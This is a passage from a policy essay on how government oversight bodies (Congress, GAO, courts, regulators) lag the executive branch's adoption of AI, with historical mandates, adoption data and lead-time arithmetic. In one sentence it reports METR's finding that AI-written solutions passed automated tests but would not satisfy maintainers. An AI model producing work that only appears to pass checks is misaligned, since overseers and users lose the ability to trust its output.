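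The White House may also soon influence what GAO chooses to do. In November 2026 a Senate committee questioned Eric Ueland, the OMB official who had counted the agencies with chatbots, about his nomination to lead GAO for a 15-year term. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* reports that he promised to be impartial and that some Republican senators were also hesitant. His boss, Vought, has said that GAO should not exist. If confirmed, Ueland would oversee audits of an office he helped run. Democrats will have more power to demand records when they take control of Congress in January, but they could not easily replace the head of GAO.

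On present evidence, premise 4 is weak. GAO is losing staff while it waits for AI to make the rest more productive, and courts can't easily work faster. Congress has kept up with the agencies in access to chatbots but not in getting the information it needs to use them well. If the executive's output grew by only 5 percent a year, the fifth row of the table would be a better guide than the fourth, and the gap would be about 75 percent larger than with reviews held flat.

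### Reports to Congress that AI drafts

Congress also learns about the executive from reports that agencies must send it. Emil Michael's claim that AI can cut the drafting of such a report from 200 hours to five matters because the Pentagon must send so many. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) counts 513 new requirements for reports or briefings in 2000 and 1,429 in 2020, but not how many the department delivered. About two thirds of the active requirements apply only if some other event happens, so many may produce no report in a given year.

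Michael's figures are also rough. According to DefenseScoop, he was imagining an employee who loads all the papers into the tool and asks for a draft. He did not name a report or say that anyone had timed the work. If each of the 1,429 requirements led to a 200-hour report, the drafting would take about 160 people a year. At five hours per report, it would take four people a year. The real saving must be smaller, since some requirements call only for a briefing and others never take effect.

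Drafting is only one step in producing a report. When GAO looked at the process, the Pentagon's legislative office needed three to six months to find the requirements in new laws and assign them, and some offices said it often sent them to the wrong office. Other officials then had to review and sign each report. A report drafted in five hours would still wait for the same reviews and signatures. The department did not consistently track whether its reports were late, so Congress could not easily have told whether faster drafting had helped.

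It is also unclear who reads the reports. Committee staff told GAO that they had trouble finding earlier reports because most arrived on paper. A 2022 law requires agencies to send copies to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online. Dave Zvenyach, a government technology expert, compared that collection with the Clerk of the House's list of required reports. He found matching reports for only 266 of the list's 3,297 requirements, or 8 percent, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026).

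Congress may still have received the other 92 percent. Agencies send a report to Congress first and deposit a copy afterwards, the law exempts some committees, and the collection began only in October 2023. The Clerk's list also leaves out thousands of reports that go to committees, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach*, and nobody has a full list. Congress therefore cannot reliably tell which reports it is owed or which are missing.

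Zvenyach's project also shows how AI can help overseers. He could match 22 percent of reports to requirements by the laws they cited. He then had a language model propose matches and checked them against details such as the agency's name, which raised the share to 62 percent. When asked to recall which law required a report, the model was right in one case out of eight, so he stopped using it for that. The remaining matches still need checking, but committee staff could hardly do this work by hand.

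Faster drafting could similarly help Congress. If a report takes five hours to write, a committee can reasonably ask for it every month instead of every year, and an agency can no longer object that writing it would take too long. But reading does not speed up at the same rate. Suppose a careful reader needs three hours for each report. With the hours it would once have spent on 1,429 reports, the Pentagon could draft about 57,000, which would take some 95 people a full year to read. Congress will not receive that many because it decides how many reports it wants, but the agency decides how long each one is, and with AI it can answer an awkward question with 300 fluent pages.

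Staff who receive 300 pages will probably ask a chatbot to summarise them, a use the Senate has approved for Copilot. An error in the Pentagon's draft could then reach a senator's briefing without anyone who knows the subject noticing it. Writing a report without AI forces at least one official to work through the facts, who may find a problem that Congress did not know to ask about.

Congress could reduce this risk by asking for the underlying documents. Michael's imagined employee starts with documents that already exist, so a committee could analyze them with its own tools and treat the department's draft as one interpretation. Secrecy would rule this out for some subjects. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to send committees updates in real time. That would shorten the delay further, but only if the executive agreed or Congress required it by law.

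Some reports never arrive, perhaps for reasons unrelated to drafting. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, must report to Congress every year on student loans and borrowers' complaints. According to NOTUS's *The Government's Annual Student Loan Report Required by Law Never Came Out*, the 2025 report never appeared, and the bureau published others up to six months late. A chatbot might help if the bureau was short of staff, but not if the bureau's leaders, starting with Vought, who is also its acting director, did not want the report to come out.

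### When the executive is the overseer

The CFPB is both an overseer and part of the executive. So are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and the offices that control exports or test AI models. When these bodies adopt AI slowly, they fall further behind the companies they supervise. The same slow purchasing that delays a president's plans for automated enforcement also delays an SEC tool for spotting market manipulation.

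Vaintrob expects this gap to widen even if the government's delay stays the same. Suppose a regulator is always two years behind a trading firm. The difference in what their AI can do stays constant if AI improves by a fixed amount each year, but grows if the improvement speeds up. Firms that profit from AI can also spend the profits on more of it. She warns that AI companies could end up taking consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor supervise.

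Her evidence for the current gap dates from April 2025 and includes job listings, which were four times as likely to mention AI in the private sector as in the public sector. Later figures suggest that many companies are not far ahead. In a Census Bureau survey that Rogelberg cites, only 19.5 percent of US businesses were using AI in May 2026, as were 36.1 percent of those with more than 250 employees. These shares are not directly comparable to the 43 percent of Pentagon staff who had used GenAI.mil, since a company can count as a user when only a few of its employees use AI.

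A regulator's hardest cases, however, come from large trading firms, technology platforms and AI developers rather than the average business. These companies usually get the best models early and employ people who know how to use them. The government therefore probably lags only slightly behind companies in most of the economy, but far behind them where mistakes would do the most damage. A bank that lets AI agents trade on its behalf, for example, might call for a faster regulator.

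Regulators and other overseers also depend on the companies they watch. Congressional staff use AI companies' products to help them question those companies' executives at hearings. Vaintrob warns that growing reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of its suppliers, and that a shortage of experts would leave the government more open to those suppliers' influence.

Vaintrob favours helping regulators adopt AI faster, partly because she fears that agencies that wait will adopt it in a rush. But faster adoption at an agency like the SEC would also make the executive more powerful. A system that finds every suspicious trade would give the commission's leaders a long list of people they could charge and the discretion to spare their friends. This is close to the selective enforcement that Rozenshtein fears. O'Keefe and colleagues list the trade-off between congressional oversight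 and executive capacity as an open question, and they suggest speeding up AI adoption in the other branches, especially the courts, to keep the branches in balance.

The trade-off is much less severe for some tasks. If the government's standards institute, NIST, could test a new AI model in a day instead of a month, officials would know more about the companies that build them and would gain almost no new power over individual citizens. But if the SEC used a tool that selects people for investigation to keep up with traders, the courts would need some way to keep up with the SEC.

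## How long the delay lasts and what it is good for

An agency that started on the imagined claims tool in April 2027 would probably have it in service between 2029 and 2031. Premise 3 of the inertia argument, that the causes of slowness will persist, implies that later tools will take about as long. Some people go further and conclude that overseers need not prepare yet. Testing the premise requires evidence about how long governments stay slow, while testing the conclusion requires comparing that delay with the time overseers need to get ready.

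### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The best-known argument that AI adoption will stay slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe four steps. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations change their structures and rules. A better model does little to speed up the later steps.

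They think changes to organisations are the hardest to predict because many people have to agree to them. One of their examples is the US government's air traffic control system, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, according to figures from their essay that a critic discusses in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Use has grown since then, but much of it is still light. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent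 of people said in May 2026 that they used generative AI at work or at home, but only a quarter of those users, about 16 percent of everyone, used it every day.

One of the guide's examples also supports the other side. "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically switches to thinking when a question seems to need it. Within days, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. The product change raised use more in days than almost a year of waiting for people to learn had. Vendors can make the same kind of change to government software by adding AI to programs that agencies already use.

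*After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most earlier technologies. Among other evidence, it cites ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the earliest users will try anything with enough publicity, and that nobody can reorganise their work in two months. Both could be right, since Epoch's figure counts people who have started using ChatGPT, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much people have changed the way they work. The amount of change is the better measure for systems that decide benefits or taxes.

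Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is too narrow to fully support the inertia argument. It explains why AI should change jobs and the economy slowly. In a May 2026 post, they treat deliberate misuse separately, because an attacker does not have to reorganise anything before doing harm. Officials who use a chatbot to choose which grants to cancel don't have to reorganise anything either. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

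### Earlier technology mandates

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, orders from the top should do little to speed up integration. Washington has issued enough such orders to test this. In December 2010, under a policy called "Cloud First", the White House told agencies to rent computing from outside data centres where they could, instead of running their own. Each agency had to move one service within 12 months and two more within 18. Officials estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could move to the cloud.

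Between 2012 and 2014, the seven agencies GAO followed went from 21 cloud services to 101, but they still spent only 2 percent of their IT budgets on them. An agency could obey the order by moving a website and an email system while leaving its main databases where they were.

The table sets this policy beside four other federal mandates.

| Mandate | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Secure ID cards for federal staff (2004) | October 2008 | In early 2015, 42 percent of civilian agencies' users had to log in with a card or similar protection |
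| IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses (2005) | June 2008 for agencies' main networks | In 2020 OMB set a new target: 80 percent of devices using only IPv6 by September 2025 |
| Cloud First (2010) | December 2011 and June 2012 | 2 percent of IT budgets at seven agencies in 2014 |
| OMB guidance on regulating AI (2019) | Summer 2019 | November 2020 |
| OMB guidance on agencies' own use of AI (2020) | October 2021 | March 2024 |

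The older mandates suggest that widespread use comes roughly a decade after an order, even when agencies meet the first deadline on paper. The last two mandates required OMB to write guidance but did not require anyone to adopt a technology.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, studied the 2019 executive order and the 2020 act behind those two rows, together with a second executive order. Searching public records in late 2022, the Stanford researchers looked for evidence that agencies had carried out 45 legal requirements. They could confirm about 27 percent of them. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16 percent, and for the remaining 58 percent there was no clear public evidence either way. (One table in the paper seems to have the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong way round.)

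Agencies did worst on a requirement to publish plans for regulating AI. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, only five of 41 agencies had posted one, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. Only 17 of 78 parent agencies had published an inventory of their AI uses. The researchers could not see work that agencies did in private. They also had to estimate which agencies the rules covered, because the orders were vague and nobody answered their request for a list.

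This evidence supports premise 3 less than it seems to. Many of the requirements were for plans, reports, guidance and expertise, and the ones agencies missed included creating an official job category for AI specialists. Agencies were therefore late in preparing to control AI that they were already using. They listed 710 uses in 2023, before OMB had finished the guidance that Congress had required by October 2021.

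At a House hearing that December, the subcommittee's Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, complained that the guidance was more than two years late and still a draft, according to MeriTalk. OMB finished it in March 2024, 29 months after the deadline. The next administration took about ten weeks to replace it. OMB can act quickly on what the president wants, even though it can be slow with unwelcome or low-priority tasks from Congress.

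### What could shorten the delay

Staff need little training to use a chatbot, and vendors subsidised the early deals, which helps explain the fast rollouts since 2023. But a tool that is cheap and easy to use can still be hard to connect to an old database.

AI agents could speed up integration itself. To replace an old system, engineers have to work out what the program does, often with poor documentation, then rewrite it, test it, move the data and switch over without interrupting payments. Agents that read and write code could do much of the early work, but few results from government systems have been published. One of the closest examples is from Morgan Stanley, which said in June 2025 that an AI tool had reviewed nine million lines of its old code that year and saved developers 280,000 hours. The tool described what the code did in plain English, and developers used the descriptions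 to write new programs. The bank measured the savings itself.

The more dramatic results come from new software, and Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues describe several in their 2026 posts. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude build a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel and passed a large share of the standard tests, but it struggled with complex optimisation and subtle errors. Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not release the code, so outsiders can't check how much the agents copied from public examples. The research group METR found that many solutions to a popular set of programming problems passed the automatic tests but would not have satisfied the software's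 maintainers.

An old benefits system often lacks the published standards and thorough tests that a compiler has, and its code may be the only complete record of how officials have interpreted decades of law. But because the old system still runs, engineers can feed the same million claims to the old and new versions and examine every difference. This makes agents' mistakes easier to find, though the old system's own mistakes will look like correct answers.

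Faster coding would still shorten only part of the job. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing a system takes six years: two to understand and rewrite the code, two to test it and move the data, and two for money, contracts and training. If agents cut the code work to two months and halved the time for testing and moving data, the project would still take three years and two months. That is a large saving, but it is still far longer than the chatbot rollouts took.

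An agent that can operate a computer could save more time by logging in to an old system with a caseworker's account and typing into the same screens, so nobody would need to rewrite the program or connect a new tool to the database. The agency would still need to authorize this, and an unreliable agent could quickly enter errors into people's records, but a leader in a hurry might accept that risk. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for agents than for any earlier technology in the table, although there is little public evidence yet that agencies use agents this way.

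### Slow now, hurried later

Vaintrob accepts most of premise 3 but draws the opposite lesson. She expects pressure on government to automate to keep growing while agencies lag. Then a crisis or a change in the administration's priorities could make them adopt AI quickly, with less time for testing, security or building their own expertise. By then AI systems would be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly. Fewer companies might supply them, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. She also expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most.

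Her evidence that the government lags was reasonable in April 2025 but uneven. Between 2017 and 2023 the share of job listings that involved AI rose from 0.5 to 2 percent in the private sector but stayed near 0.25 percent in the public sector. The 2023 shares imply a ratio of about eight to one, rather than the four to one in her main text. She also cites a survey of 839 IT managers by Amazon's cloud business, which sells to governments. Only 12 percent said their organisation had adopted generative AI, while in another survey more than 28 percent of American adults used it for work. The managers worked in schools, hospitals and charities as well as federal agencies, and the first survey measured adoption by organisations while the second measured use by individuals.

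Vaintrob describes two futures in which agencies stay slow for too long. In one, the federal government becomes largely ineffective, and she suggests building substitutes in advance, such as independent auditors, state programmes and institutions abroad. In the other, agencies adopt advanced AI late and in a rush, and she suggests preparing tools, simple rules and teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice.

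One online reader asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies adopt AI rather than avoid it. Vaintrob replied that she had in mind a damaging foreign hack, a terrorist attack that an agency had been too slow to prevent, or a flagship project that embarrassed an impatient president. Another reader doubted that outside preparation would save much time, since agencies would still have to approve the tools and train staff to use them. This is a good objection to stockpiling software, but it matters less for experts, who can start work while approvals are pending.

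The objection that matters most to the oversight lag was that governments often act against their citizens' interests, so making them more effective is not always good. Vaintrob agreed that this worried her and said she had left the question out of her article. She thinks a government too weak to govern AI would be worse. This argument is more convincing for agencies that supervise companies than for those that decide individual cases or enforce the law. A reader also pointed out that she gave no evidence that gradual adoption is safer, though she said she was fairly confident that it is.

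Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their May 2026 post that decades of accumulating procedures and veto points have made ordinary policymaking difficult, so executive action can look like the only way to get anything done about AI. Slow institutions may therefore add to the president's power even before agencies adopt much AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer Congress and the agencies to get better at ordinary policymaking.

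### Adoption under pressure

The pandemic allows a partial test of Vaintrob's argument. In March 2020 OMB told agencies to use telework as widely as possible. Among federal employees who answered the government's yearly survey, 3 percent worked from home every day before the pandemic and 59 percent did at its height. The Defense Department set up a temporary version of Microsoft Teams, and by mid-April more than 900,000 people had accounts. To move that fast, it used a version suitable only for its least sensitive work, and replaced it with a more secure one in 2021.

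A 2010 law had made agencies write telework policies, and many staff already had laptops and secure connections. A crisis can quickly widen the use of something an organisation already has.

Paying unemployment benefits went badly because millions of Americans lost their jobs at once, and state agencies had to do it through computer systems that few people knew how to change. At the 2023 House hearing, economist Samuel Hammond blamed much of the queueing for benefits on mainframe technology that was 50 or 60 years old. New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL. Despite the urgency, no order could modernize those systems in a few weeks.

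States and Congress dropped safeguards instead. A new programme let applicants certify their own eligibility, and states paid many claims before checking them. GAO estimated that fraud cost $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. Much of the benefit money reached people who needed it, and slower payments would also have done harm. But the episode supports Vaintrob's fear that officials give up safeguards when they hurry.

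A sudden push can also tighten security. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had stolen records of about 22 million people. The White House gave agencies 30 days to fix their worst weaknesses, and the share of civilian users who had to log in with a card or similar protection soon rose from 42 to 72 percent. Agencies had been issuing the cards for years, so they mainly had to start requiring them.

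These cases suggest what a rushed adoption of AI might look like. Because the accounts already exist, agencies could quickly give staff more powerful chatbots and tell them to follow the answers. They could waive tests just as quickly. Connecting the chatbots to old records would still take years, so caseworkers might paste claimants' details into a chat window and copy the recommendation back by hand. AI would then influence more decisions without the logs that a properly built system could keep for auditors.

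### When delay justifies waiting

Even if the executive won't be able to use an AI system for years, overseers may need to act now because they need time to prepare. They can wait only if preparing takes less time than the executive's delay, and then for no longer than the difference. An auditor who needs three years to prepare can wait up to seven years if the delay is ten years, but is already a year late if it is two.

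Suppose that in April 2027 a congressional committee wants software that can examine thousands of the claims tool's decisions and find unexplained patterns. If it is too late to include the money in the next budget, new funding takes about 18 months. Security approval in the House often takes a year or more, and staff might need six months to learn the tool and use it in an inquiry. These steps take three years if done one after another, or two if the security review and the budget process overlap completely. The table compares that lead time with several delays discussed earlier.

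| What the executive does | Delay (D) | If overseers start on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| A few officials sort a list with a chatbot | Days | They are two to three years late |
| An agency builds the claims tool | 2 to 4 years | Between one year late and two years early |
| The government carries out a broad programme, on Goldsmith's forecast | 3 to 5 years or more | On time, or up to three years early |
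| An agency first replaces a major old system | 7 to 14 years | Four to twelve years early |

Waiting is safe only in the last row, which is based on how long the Defense Department took to replace its health record system and how long VA expects to take to replace its own. Even there, agents could shorten the delay. Overseers also usually start later than the agency. The 2025 inventory listed 1,479 uses that agencies were still buying or developing, and Congress may not learn what one of these does until it is in service. The lead time also doesn't include disputes over records, which can last longer than the purchase.

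Because nobody knows D exactly, a delay that is longer than L on average isn't enough to justify waiting. Suppose that preparing early costs an extra $10 million, and that a year without effective oversight would cost claimants $60 million. If waiting means a one in four chance that the agency finishes a year before the committee is ready, it has an expected cost of $15 million. The committee should then prepare now, even if the agency will probably be late.

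The best argument for waiting is that early purchases may soon be useless. A committee that chose its software in 2027 might first use it in 2030, when much better models would be available. If the claims tool did not arrive until 2035, the committee might have replaced its software two or three times before it had anything to examine. Early rules can also become outdated quickly. The Biden administration's "rights-impacting" category lasted only about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The reviewer in Jotwell reads their essay as implying that early AI safety laws would be premature.

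The AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to the idea that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, want governments to invest now in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They say this requires legislation, funding and early warning systems, among other things.

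Software goes out of date, which is a good reason to delay buying it, but most of the lead time is spent on things that last longer. A legal right to an agency's decision records, a budget line, a faster security review and a trained investigator all remain useful when a better model comes out. Vaintrob similarly recommends safeguards that don't depend on a particular technology, so that they still work as AI improves. If the committee arranged its funding, approval process and access to records in advance, it might need only six months to choose and learn new software. It could then wait until the claims tool was nearly ready and buy the best product available.

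Some of these preparations also cost much less if they are made before the agency buys the system. In 2027 Congress could require the agency's contract to make the vendor log every recommendation, the model version that produced it and whether the caseworker followed it. Building these logs into a new system is cheap. If Congress waited until 2031, the agency might have to renegotiate the contract, and there would be no such record of the decisions it had already made.
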